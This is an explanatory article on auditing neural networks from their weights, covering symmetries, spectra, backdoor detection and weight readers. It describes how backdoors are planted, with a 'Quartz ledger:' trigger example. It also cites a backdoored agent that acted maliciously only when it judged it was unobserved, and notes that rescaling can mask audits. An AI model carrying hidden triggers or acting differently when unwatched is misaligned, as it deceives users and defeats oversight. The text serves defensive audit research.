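# Reading neural networks from their weights without running them

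## What a weights file contains and what counts as not running the model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. When a developer releases a model, most of what other people download is a file of these weights. People usually learn about a model by running it, which means feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs or at the intermediate numbers, called activations. One pass from input to output is called a forward pass. Weight analysis instead examines the file itself.

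Around 2020 researchers began to treat collections of trained weights as data. Early projects predicted a network's performance directly from its parameters, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* by Han, Wang and colleagues (2026). In the same period IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect sabotaged models. The programme trained 19,264 networks as test cases, roughly half of them with hidden behaviour, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). The networks range from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters and take up about 3.3 terabytes in total.

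### A network of nine numbers

Nine numbers are enough for a working example. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant (its bias) and replaces a negative result with zero. That last step is an activation function known as ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the two neurons plus one more bias:

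```
h1 = max(0, 1·x1 + 2·x2 − 1)
h2 = max(0, 3·x1 − 1·x2 + 0)
y  = 2·h1 − 1·h2 + 1
```

For the input (1, 2), the first neuron gives 4, the second gives 1, and the output is 8 − 1 + 1 = 8. For the input (0, −1), the first neuron's sum is −3, so it gives 0, the second gives 1, and the output is 0.

The weights file for this network holds a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), the biases −1 and 0, the outgoing weights 2 and −1, and the final bias 1. The rule for combining these nine numbers, called the architecture, is stored separately in a configuration file or in code, and without it the numbers don't determine what the network computes. An attacker can hide behaviour in the architecture too. Reese and colleagues left such attacks out of most of their work because, they argued, a buyer can fairly easily check a network's definition against the published one. The methods in the following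 sections also assume a known, standard architecture.

### Neuron symmetry

Different files can hold the same network. The table shows the original file, a version with the two hidden neurons swapped, and the original with the first neuron's incoming numbers multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight divided by ten.

| File | First neuron (weights; bias) | Second neuron (weights; bias) | Outgoing weights | Hidden values at (1, 2) | Output |
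|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2; −1 | 3, −1; 0 | 2, −1 | 4, 1 | 8 |
| Neurons swapped | 3, −1; 0 | 1, 2; −1 | −1, 2 | 1, 4 | 8 |
| First neuron rescaled | 10, 20; −10 | 3, −1; 0 | 0.2, −1 | 40, 1 | 8 |

The outputs agree for every input, not only for (1, 2). Swapping works because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. Rescaling works because max(0, 10z) equals 10 times max(0, z), so the factor of ten passes through the neuron and the smaller outgoing weight cancels it. In the notation of *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a computes the same thing as one with αw, αb and a/α, for any positive α. Swapping works under any activation function, but rescaling fails for the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh, as Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out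 in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*.

A layer of d neurons can be reordered in d! ways and rescaled by d free positive factors without changing the function. The nine-number network has two orderings and two free factors. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the number of orderings has 2,568 digits. Deng and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, under a mild smoothness condition, reordering and positive rescaling are the only transformations of the whole parameter space that always preserve the function. Particular networks can have additional symmetries. In the nine-number network, if the second neuron's outgoing weight were zero, its three incoming numbers could take any value. It is less clear how often such extra symmetries occur, but *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, given suitable layer widths, a set of weight settings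 with non-zero volume has none.

Comparing two separately trained networks number by number is therefore almost useless to an auditor. A statistic that changes when a neuron is rescaled also depends partly on how the weights happen to be stored. Some methods sort the neurons first or use a reader that ignores their order, and the section on predicting a network's properties describes them.

### Singular values

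Many methods describe a weight matrix by its singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part takes one input direction to one output direction and multiplies it by a strength, the singular value. Consider the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3):

```
input (0.6,  0.8)  →  (6·0.6 + 8·0.8,  4·0.6 − 3·0.8)  =  (10, 0)
input (0.8, −0.6)  →  (6·0.8 − 8·0.6,  4·0.8 + 3·0.6)  =  (0, 5)
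```

Both inputs have length 1 and they are at right angles, as are the two outputs. The singular values are therefore 10 and 5, and every other input is a combination of these two. The matrix is the sum of one part with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (4, −3). Each part occupies a single row in this example, but in general each part fills the whole matrix. The list 10, 5 is the matrix's spectrum. Some authors use the squares instead, here 100 and 25, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its transpose.

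Swapping the two rows, which corresponds to swapping two neurons, leaves the singular values at 10 and 5. Rescaling the first row by a factor of ten changes them to 100 and 5, even though a matching change in the next layer would keep the network's function the same. Singular values therefore stay the same when neurons are reordered but can change when neurons are rescaled.

### Transformers, fine-tunes and adapters

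Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, in most of its experiments. A lookup table called the embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token. That vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

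Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has four matrices, usually written Q, K, V and O. Q and K determine how much one position draws on another, and V and O determine what information it takes. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It resembles the nine-number network but is much larger, and the order of its hidden neurons is equally arbitrary.

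Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, typically on a narrower set of examples. When an auditor has a trusted copy of the starting model, that copy is called the base model, and the model under examination is called the suspect model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference, ΔW. In the models Khilar trained, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Nearly everything in the suspect file therefore comes from the base model, and subtraction removes it.

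This subtraction works despite neuron symmetry because a fine-tune starts from the base model's weights and stays close to them, so the neuron in position 40 is still recognisably the same neuron afterwards. Two networks trained from different random starts don't share a numbering in this way. Reese and colleagues found that using a single source model made detection by weight analysis significantly easier, so they trained their test networks from scratch where they could.

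A LoRA adapter stores a fine-tune in compressed form. The trainer keeps each original matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and the model then computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 and r = 16, the adapter needs 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. The product BA is the weight difference, so an auditor can compute it from the adapter file without any subtraction. It has at most r non-zero singular values. In the example above, an adapter with r = 1 can express the part with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0) as the column (1, 0) times the row (6, 8). Doubling B and halving A changes every non-zero number in the adapter file but not BA, which is a good reason to analyze the product rather than B and A separately. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) analyzes the product for 196 matrices per adapter, seven in each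 of the 28 layers of a small Qwen model.

### Backdoors and how to score a detector

A backdoor, which TrojAI calls a "trojan", is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Khilar built one by training small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples began with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agreed with the user. If a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. In image models the trigger can be a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a sepia tint over the whole picture. Attackers can install backdoors by poisoning the training data or editing the weights directly.

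The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts, and ordinary accuracy on 96 prompts without the trigger. A working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 for these models, so normal testing doesn't reveal it.

It is not always clear what counts as a trojan. Reese and colleagues kept getting false alarms, because a network that consistently gets one category wrong may contain a trojan or may be badly trained. Networks also learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a network has found a real weakness that nobody planted.

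Detectors are usually judged by AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TrojAI first ranked its entrants by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident errors, and switched to AUC after teams had put a lot of effort into adjusting their stated probabilities. AUC does not specify the score above which a model should be flagged, and that threshold matters when screening many models. With one false alarm per hundred clean models, a screen of three million clean models would flag 30,000 of them.

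### Why read weights at all

The most obvious reason is that the auditor does not know the trigger. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens in SmolLM2's vocabulary, which allows about 5.8 × 10^18 four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million prompts per second would take roughly 185,000 years. Search methods do much better, but they still have to run the suspect model on guessed inputs.

A model may also behave differently under test than in use. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which a backdoored AI agent acted maliciously only when it inferred that no human was overseeing it. A model cannot react to a check that never runs it.

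The auditor usually cannot inspect the training data either, so the weights are often the most complete evidence an outsider has. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' disclosure out of 100, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Downloadable models are little better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

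The number of public models is another reason to read weights without running them. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, holds more than three million, and it gained about two million repositories (a count that seems to include datasets and applications) in the first ten months of 2026, according to a report in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). More than 170,000 models there derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) base their case mainly on this volume. They argue that running probe inputs through every uploaded adapter is too slow, and that it doesn't work well anyway when nobody knows the trigger.

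These arguments concern resources, safety and access. They do not show that weight analysis is more accurate than running the model, and in TrojAI it probably was not. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew. This method runs the suspect model and works backwards to an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Weight analysis was faster and did best on smaller models with clean examples available for comparison. The threat also remains mostly confined to the laboratory so far. TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attacks when they applied their detectors to models in public repositories.

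### A scale of what the checker runs

The following scale sorts published methods called weight analysis by how much they execute, from nothing to the most.

| What the checker runs | An example | What else the example needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute 20 statistics from the attention matrices of a LoRA adapter | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, to fit the detector |
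| Only the trusted base model | Khilar records how each token is represented inside the base model, then measures how strongly the weight difference acts on it | The base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it |
| The suspect model on generated inputs | Trigger inversion by optimising an input until the model misbehaves | A search budget and some idea of what misbehaviour would look like |
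| The suspect model on real data | Crosscoders, which compare two models' activations on the same text | On the order of 100 million tokens of text and tens of hours of GPU time, by Khilar's account |

"Weights-only" applies to the first two rows, where the suspect model never runs. "Data-free" is a separate property, meaning that a method needs no example inputs. A search that starts from random text can be data-free even if it runs the suspect model thousands of times.

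The second row is a sensible place to draw the line. Khilar's method runs every token in the vocabulary through the base model after each of five neutral sentence openings, which requires 245,760 forward passes for SmolLM2. This takes under fifteen minutes, and the auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect. It doesn't expose the auditor to untrusted behaviour, because the base model is the one artefact the auditor already trusts. The method depends on that trust being justified.

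A method's label in the literature does not reliably show which row it belongs in. Reese and colleagues define weight analysis as needing no inference on any input, but they include analysis of the Hessian, which measures how sharply a network's error curves as the weights change. That error is measured on examples, so calculating the Hessian ordinarily means running the suspect model on data, which puts the technique in the last row. Khilar likewise cites a trained "weight-reading" model that still runs the network it reads.

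A method that doesn't run the model being audited may still need other models and labels for them. Someone had to supply the 500 adapters used to build the detector in the first row, and someone had to know which of them were bad. The auditor must also open the weights file, which can be risky. Researchers have found models in public repositories that carry ordinary malicious code, and protecting against that is a matter for conventional software security.

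### Three different questions

An auditor may want to know how good or capable a network is, whether it contains something hidden, or how it computes its outputs. People often credit a method that answers one of these questions with answering another, so it helps to define success in advance.

A method for predicting a network's quality succeeds if the number or ranking it derives from the weights agrees with measured performance, for networks unlike those used to develop the method. These claims are the easiest to check, since anyone with a test set can run the network afterwards and compare.

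The least informative result of a search for hidden behaviour is a verdict of "backdoored" or "clean", which an auditor can judge only by the detector's record on other models. Finding the trigger, or part of it, is more useful. In the "Quartz ledger:" case, Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens. An auditor with that word can try the likely completions and confirm the backdoor in minutes, although this step requires running the model. A "clean" verdict can't be confirmed this way. Cryptographic results, which a later section covers, also show that an attacker who constructs the weights deliberately can plant some backdoors that no efficient inspection can find.

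The three lines of arithmetic near the start of this section fully explain how the nine-number network computes. The same formula written out for nine billion weights would be equally complete but would explain nothing. A network that large needs a much shorter description that correctly predicts the outputs for new inputs and what happens when someone changes particular weights. Khilar's method for finding triggers does not meet the second requirement. When Khilar reset every weight the method had scanned to its base-model value, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on those weights, even though they were enough to identify the trigger.

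## Judging how well a network was trained from the spectrum of its weight matrices

Before training, a weight matrix contains only random numbers, and mathematicians can precisely predict the spectrum of such a matrix. Training then pushes some singular values far outside the predicted range. Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued since 2018 that the shape of the spectrum indicates how well the network was trained. Their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, measures that shape from the weights file without running the model, and needs no data or GPU.

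### From a matrix to an exponent

The analyst takes one layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns, transposes it if necessary so that N is at least as large as M, and computes the M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. Each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value of W, divided by N. A convolutional layer in an image model has several matrices, one for each position in its filter. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analyzed each of these separately, mainly because that was the fastest option.

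If the entries of W are independent random numbers with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix fall between σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))². This is the Marchenko-Pastur law. With a variance of 1 and four times as many rows as columns, it gives:

```
√(M/N)     = √(1/4)      = 0.5
lower edge = (1 − 0.5)²  = 0.25
upper edge = (1 + 0.5)²  = 2.25
```

An eigenvalue of 5 in that layer almost certainly comes from training, but a layer without such outliers may still have learned something. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) cites a theorem under which one added direction produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds σ²√(M/N), which is 0.5 in this example. The eigenvalues from weaker learned directions stay within the range expected from random weights.

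In a trained layer, the density of large eigenvalues usually falls off gradually, and the analyst fits a power law to this tail, with the density at eigenvalue λ proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 2^α, which is 4 if α is 2 and 64 if α is 6. A small α means a heavy tail, with relatively many large eigenvalues.

The fit also needs a point where the tail begins. WeightWatcher tries many starting points and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. A simpler method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest eigenvalues and compares every one of them with the same reference, the largest eigenvalue outside that group:

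```
α = 1 + k / (sum of ln(eigenvalue / reference))

9, 6, 4        (reference: 3)     α = 1 + 3 / 2.08  = 2.4
2.2, 2.1, 2.0  (reference: 1.9)   α = 1 + 3 / 0.298 = 11.1
```

The first list is spread out, as in a trained layer. The second is crowded just below the random edge at 2.25. Three eigenvalues are far too few for a real fit, and Loftus recommends using this estimator only on layers with at least 50.

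The last step is to average α over the layers. A variant, usually called weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging. α alone measures only the shape of the spectrum. Doubling every weight in a matrix makes all the eigenvalues four times larger, which changes weighted alpha but not α.

Published guidance on reading α is inconsistent. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) considers a layer well-regularized if α is between 2 and 4, overfitted if it is below 2, and nearly random and under-trained if it is above 4. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also treats 2 as a firm lower limit but sets the upper limit at 5 or 6, depending on the matrix's shape. A layer with an α of 4.5 is therefore under-trained according to the first paper but healthy according to the second.

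### Heavy-tail theory and its first evidence

Martin and Mahoney borrow their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, from the physics of strongly correlated systems, where power laws are common. In this theory, a network that learns well builds up correlations at many scales, these correlations produce the heavy tail, and a smaller α goes with a better model. The theory is partly empirical. Martin and colleagues suggest several possible mechanisms and say it is unclear whether a single one is responsible in every case.

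To test it, they collected hundreds of public models, mostly for images and text, computed several statistics from the weights and compared them with the accuracies others had reported. The table shows how much of the variation in test error a straight-line fit explains (R²) in four series of image classifiers.

| Series | Number of models | R² using the largest eigenvalue alone | R² using weighted alpha |
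|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These figures are high, but three of the series have six models or fewer, and the models within a series differ mainly in depth, so almost any statistic that changes steadily with depth would also produce high figures. The heavy-tail fit helps only in the two ResNet series. The broader comparison is harder to interpret. It covers 108 of more than 400 models because Martin and colleagues included only architectures with at least five models and a positive correlation between the statistic and test error, so its average can't show how often the method fails.

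Their comparison of two language models, OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 small, is more informative. The two have the same architecture, but GPT-2 small had more and better training data. A lower weighted alpha should indicate a better model, yet GPT scored 7.0 and GPT-2 small scored 9.6, because a group of GPT's layers had abnormally small largest eigenvalues. The plain exponent ranked the two correctly. It reached 12 in some layers of GPT but was 6 or below in every layer of GPT-2 small. However, it did not separate the better models from each other, averaging 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for GPT-2 large and 3.81 for GPT-2 extra-large.

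Typical values of α also depend on the architecture. They rise from about 2 to about 5 through the convolutional layers of a VGG network, stay near 2 through most of a deep ResNet, and vary erratically up to about 8 in a DenseNet. In the 2021 journal version of *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

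### Why the spectrum might predict quality

These correlations had no rigorous statistical explanation for years. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. Mahoney is a co-author, so this support comes from within the same research programme.

Their argument starts from the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian score. It is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weight settings that seemed plausible beforehand, and a model that fits the data only at a few finely tuned settings scores badly. Wilson and colleagues split the network at its last layer. Everything before that layer turns an input into a list of features, and the last matrix W turns the features into outputs. Calculating the marginal likelihood normally requires the features of every training example, which means running the network on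 its training data. They avoid this by assuming that the network fits its training targets exactly and with the smallest possible W. The negative log of the marginal likelihood, which they call the free energy, then depends only on the eigenvalues of WᵀW:

```
F = (λ/2m)·(sum of eigenvalues) − (1/2m)·(sum of their logs) + ½·log(2π/λ)
```

In this formula, m is the number of outputs, and λ (no longer an eigenvalue) sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. A lower result is better. The formula leaves out terms that depend only on the dataset, so its values are comparable only between models trained on the same data.

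If we choose the λ that minimizes F for a given model, F equals a constant plus half the log of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For the two-by-two matrix in the previous section, with eigenvalues 100 and 25, the means are 62.5 and 50 and the extra term is 0.11. The term would be zero if the eigenvalues were equal, so a perfectly even spectrum gets the best score. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails are better.

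In the second half of the argument, Wilson and colleagues assume that the spectrum follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution with two parameters, κ and β, in which raising κ or lowering β makes the tail heavier. They prove that, for very large matrices whose smallest eigenvalues are close to zero, F is lowest at one value of κ/β, a ratio they call the heaviness. A tail can therefore be too heavy as well as too light. With the ratio held at its best value, F keeps falling as κ rises. This doesn't favour heavier tails in the usual sense, because β rises along with κ and cuts off the far end of the tail sooner. The heaviness is also proportional to the average eigenvalue, so its best value largely reflects the overall size of the weights.

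The free energy had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.71 for ImageNet classifiers from the torchvision library, where −1 would be perfect. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion. With six models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the language-model results are only suggestive.

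Within a single training run, free energy and test error agreed much more closely, with correlations above 0.92 for a ResNet-50 and two Pythia models. For the image models, however, Wilson and colleagues had to choose λ by finding the point in training where test error was lowest. When they set λ from the current weights instead, the correlation was very poor, because that choice assumes every checkpoint is already optimal. An auditor without test data could not choose λ from the test error.

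Their appendix contains some of the strongest evidence against the earlier metrics. The table shows the rank correlation between each statistic and accuracy for image classifiers pooled across architectures. Lower values of each statistic are supposed to be better, so a good predictor would have a correlation close to −1 in every row.

| Image classifiers | Weighted alpha | Plain α | Free energy |
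|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights | −0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Current torchvision weights, excluding the two types below | 0.53 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | −0.45 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

No statistic has the right sign in all four rows. Weighted alpha has the right sign for the weights that Martin and colleagues studied but the wrong sign for newer ones. Among ResNets alone, its correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the current weights are over-regularized in some sense because developers have tuned them so finely for performance.

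### Trends that reverse when models are pooled

Martin and Mahoney themselves found another serious problem. The organizers of a 2020 contest to predict how well networks would perform on new data released about 150 image classifiers in groups of equal depth. Within a group, the networks differed mainly in training settings such as batch size and dropout. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found that a lower α went with higher test accuracy in every group, as their theory predicts. But when they pooled all the networks for one of the two tasks, reading house numbers, a lower α went with lower accuracy.

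This is a Simpson's paradox. For example, if shallow networks have exponents of 3 to 4 and accuracies of 90 to 92%, and deep ones have exponents of 5 to 6 and accuracies of 94 to 96%, then lower exponents can go with higher accuracy at each depth even though higher exponents go with higher accuracy across the whole set. In the contest data, by contrast, the largest eigenvalue showed the expected trend across the pooled house-number models but the wrong trend within each group.

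Martin and Mahoney reply that shape and scale carry different information and that weighted alpha, which combines them, removes the paradox. It did for the house-number models, where its rank correlation with accuracy averaged −0.53 within groups. On the other task it averaged 0.11, compared with −0.41 for the plain exponent, and in one group it was 0.70 in the wrong direction. Martin and Mahoney believe many of the networks in that task were overtrained. They may be right, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it is overtrained and may be using the metric to find out. It is safer to compare exponents only between networks of the same architecture and depth.

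### Effects of matrix shape

Layers within one network can differ in shape, and a difference in shape alone changes the fitted exponent. The last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset has 512 rows and 100 columns. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a random matrix with that shape and unit variance run from about 0.31 to 2.08, while those of a square one run from 0 to 4. The narrower range makes the tail look steeper. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can therefore mistake a well-trained layer of this shape for a poorly trained one.

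Hu and colleagues correct the bias by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks with the same ratio of rows to columns, pooling the blocks' eigenvalues and fitting the exponent to the pool. Most of their evidence is indirect. They used the corrected exponents to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) was 79.4, against 96.0 with the uncorrected exponents. The correction has its own settings, including block size, and some of the smallest blocks gave results no better than the original method. The paper shows that the bias is real and that reducing it helps with pruning, but not that the corrected exponent ranks finished models reliably.

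### Label noise and training settings

In the first of a set of experiments published in March 2026, Loftus trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits after replacing between 0 and 100% of the training labels with random ones, in 21 steps. The exponent of one middle layer's spectrum predicted accuracy on clean test data with an R² of 0.984 at noise levels not used in the fit. The best measure of weight size had an R² of 0.149.

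In the second experiment all the labels were correct, and Loftus varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 configurations. The exponent's R² fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the total size of the weights. Loftus's explanation is that a network has to spread its changes over many directions to memorize random labels, which alters the shape of the spectrum, while different settings on clean data mostly alter its scale. This doesn't quite contradict Martin and Mahoney's contest results, because the 180 configurations mix widths and depths, and pooling across depth reversed the trend in the contest. Testing across mixed configurations does match the situation of an auditor who has one unfamiliar network and no similar networks to compare it with.

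Loftus therefore proposes the exponent as a test of data quality. A detector calibrated on artificial noise estimated the share of real annotation mistakes with an error of 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and 9 points when about 40% were. The detector needs only the weights of the suspect model, but the analyst must first train reference networks at known noise levels, which takes a lot of compute.

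A fixed threshold for α would not be a good substitute for comparing networks. The first layer of one digit network trained on completely shuffled labels had an α of 3.5, inside the range that *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* gives for a well-regularized layer, but the network's test accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing. After training on correct labels, the same layer had an α of 2.1, so α was informative here only when compared between the two networks. Wilson and colleagues likewise found that their heavy-tailed distribution fitted a network trained on permuted labels very well, so a heavy tail alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

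A model can have a larger share of healthy layers and still perform worse. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares a standard language model with a variant that replaces the normalization step with a function that limits the size of activations. In one pair trained on 118 million tokens, 92% of the variant's layers had exponents below 6, compared with 64% of the standard model's, but the variant's validation loss was 28% worse.

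Supporters of the theory no longer hold that a smaller exponent α is always better. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* treats 2 as the ideal value and anything lower as a sign of overfitting, often with a loss of test accuracy. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) provides limited support, as α kept falling towards 2 on a modular addition task after the network had already fitted its training data. This limit is difficult to apply across tools. Loftus's estimate for a typical trained network ranged from 1.47 to 1.87 depending on the chosen start of the tail, and all of those values would count as overfitted.

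### What a reader may infer from a spectrum

A spectrum can help a reader judge how well a network was trained if they have comparable networks of known quality. The comparison uses the exponent of a power law fitted to the tail of each layer's spectrum. If one layer has an exponent of 12 and the same layer in sibling models is near 3, the layer is probably under-trained. If the exponents have risen since an earlier version with the same architecture and settings, it is reasonable to suspect noisier training data. The reading is unreliable if the exponent changes a lot depending on where the tail is taken to start, if the layer has fewer than about 50 eigenvalues, or if the exponent is well above 6, where the power law probably fits badly. Someone could also disguise a poor model by rescaling its neurons, which changes the singular values and therefore the exponents without changing the model's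 outputs.

The eigenvalues give the strength of each direction in a matrix but not the directions themselves, so they carry no information about which tasks or behaviours the network learned. The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) from the previous section has singular values 10 and 5, and so does the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 5). But the first turns the input (0.6, 0.8) into (10, 0), and the second into (6, 4). A model that translates French and one that writes malicious code could in principle have identical spectra.

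Fine-tuned models are also harder to judge from their spectra, because no singular value can move by more than the overall size of the change to its matrix, and the ordinary fine-tunes that Khilar measured changed the weights by only about 0.1%. A backdoor added by a change that small would leave the exponents almost the same as the base model's. Detectors that use spectral features to classify backdoored models need known examples to learn from. Methods that look for what a model learned in fine-tuning use the singular vectors of the weight difference, which retain the directions of the change.

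## Training a model to predict a network's properties from its weights

Martin and Mahoney used a theory to choose a single statistic, the exponent α. A researcher can instead collect thousands of networks with known properties and use a learning algorithm to find which features of the weights predict those properties. The result is a weight reader, a model that takes another network's weights as its input.

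### Building and testing a weight reader

The researcher starts by training a model zoo, a large collection of networks that differ in their data, training settings or random starting values. Each network gets a label, such as its test accuracy or the name of its training dataset. The researcher then trains another model, the weight reader, to predict the labels from the weights, using part of the zoo for training and the rest for testing. The researcher should also test the reader on networks made in other ways. This last test matters most for auditing, because the suspect model almost never comes from the zoo. Labeling the zoo's networks by accuracy requires running them, but many trained readers need only the suspect model's weights. Later sections cover readers trained with the labels "backdoored" and "clean" to detect backdoors, and newer readers that answer in words.

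Two groups published large zoos of trained networks in February 2020. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues at Google (2020, *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*) trained about 120,000 image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). All share one architecture with 4,970 weights and differ in settings such as the learning rate and the optimizer. The best predictor was an ensemble of decision trees that took 56 numbers as input: the mean, the variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases in each of the four layers. It predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984 to 0.993, depending on the dataset. With all the raw weights as input instead, the ensemble reached 0.970 to 0.989.

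These figures probably overstate what the method can do. Many of the randomly chosen settings made training fail, so a large share of the zoo performs no better than guessing, and failed networks are easy to spot. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every near-chance network and above 0.1 in all the others. Predictions from the training settings alone had an R² of 0.92 to 0.94.

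Predictors did worse on networks whose training dataset or architecture differed from that of the networks they were fitted to. Unterthiner and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. A τ of 0.60 means that the predictor puts 80% of all pairs in the right order. Predictors scored 0.85 to 0.93 on networks trained on the same dataset as those they were fitted to, and 0.60 to 0.80 on networks trained on another. A predictor fitted to the small CIFAR-10 networks also ranked much larger ResNets, with a τ of 0.28, 0.59 or 0.32 depending on their width. The lowest of these means that 64% of pairs were in the right order, which is better than chance but of little use for judging one model.

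The second zoo was for predicting how someone had trained a network. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each. They saved each one at 20 points during training, which gave them 320,000 sets of weights. After discarding networks that had not learned anything, they could predict the training dataset, the optimizer, the activation function and the method of setting the initial weights fairly accurately, but not the batch size. They could predict much of this even from 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network. The most useful weights for predicting the dataset were in the first layer, whose filters respond to edges and so reflect the statistics of the training images.

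Within a short stretch of weights, the initialization method left a stronger trace than the dataset did, though an auditor usually cares far more about the data. The problem has persisted, and *WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal from the training data as competing with optimization noise, training settings and weight symmetries. To address this, it trains an encoder for weights together with an encoder for datasets, so that a network and the data it learned from end up close together in a shared space.

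Near-duplicates of training networks in the test set can also inflate a reader's score. Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of settings, but an earlier study trained three, with different random seeds, and did not keep all three together when dividing the networks into training and test sets. The variance of the target quantity among networks with the same settings was about a hundred times smaller than its variance across the whole collection. A reader could therefore score well by matching a test network to its near-duplicate in the training set, without learning anything that applies to unfamiliar networks.

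### Making a weight reader ignore neuron order

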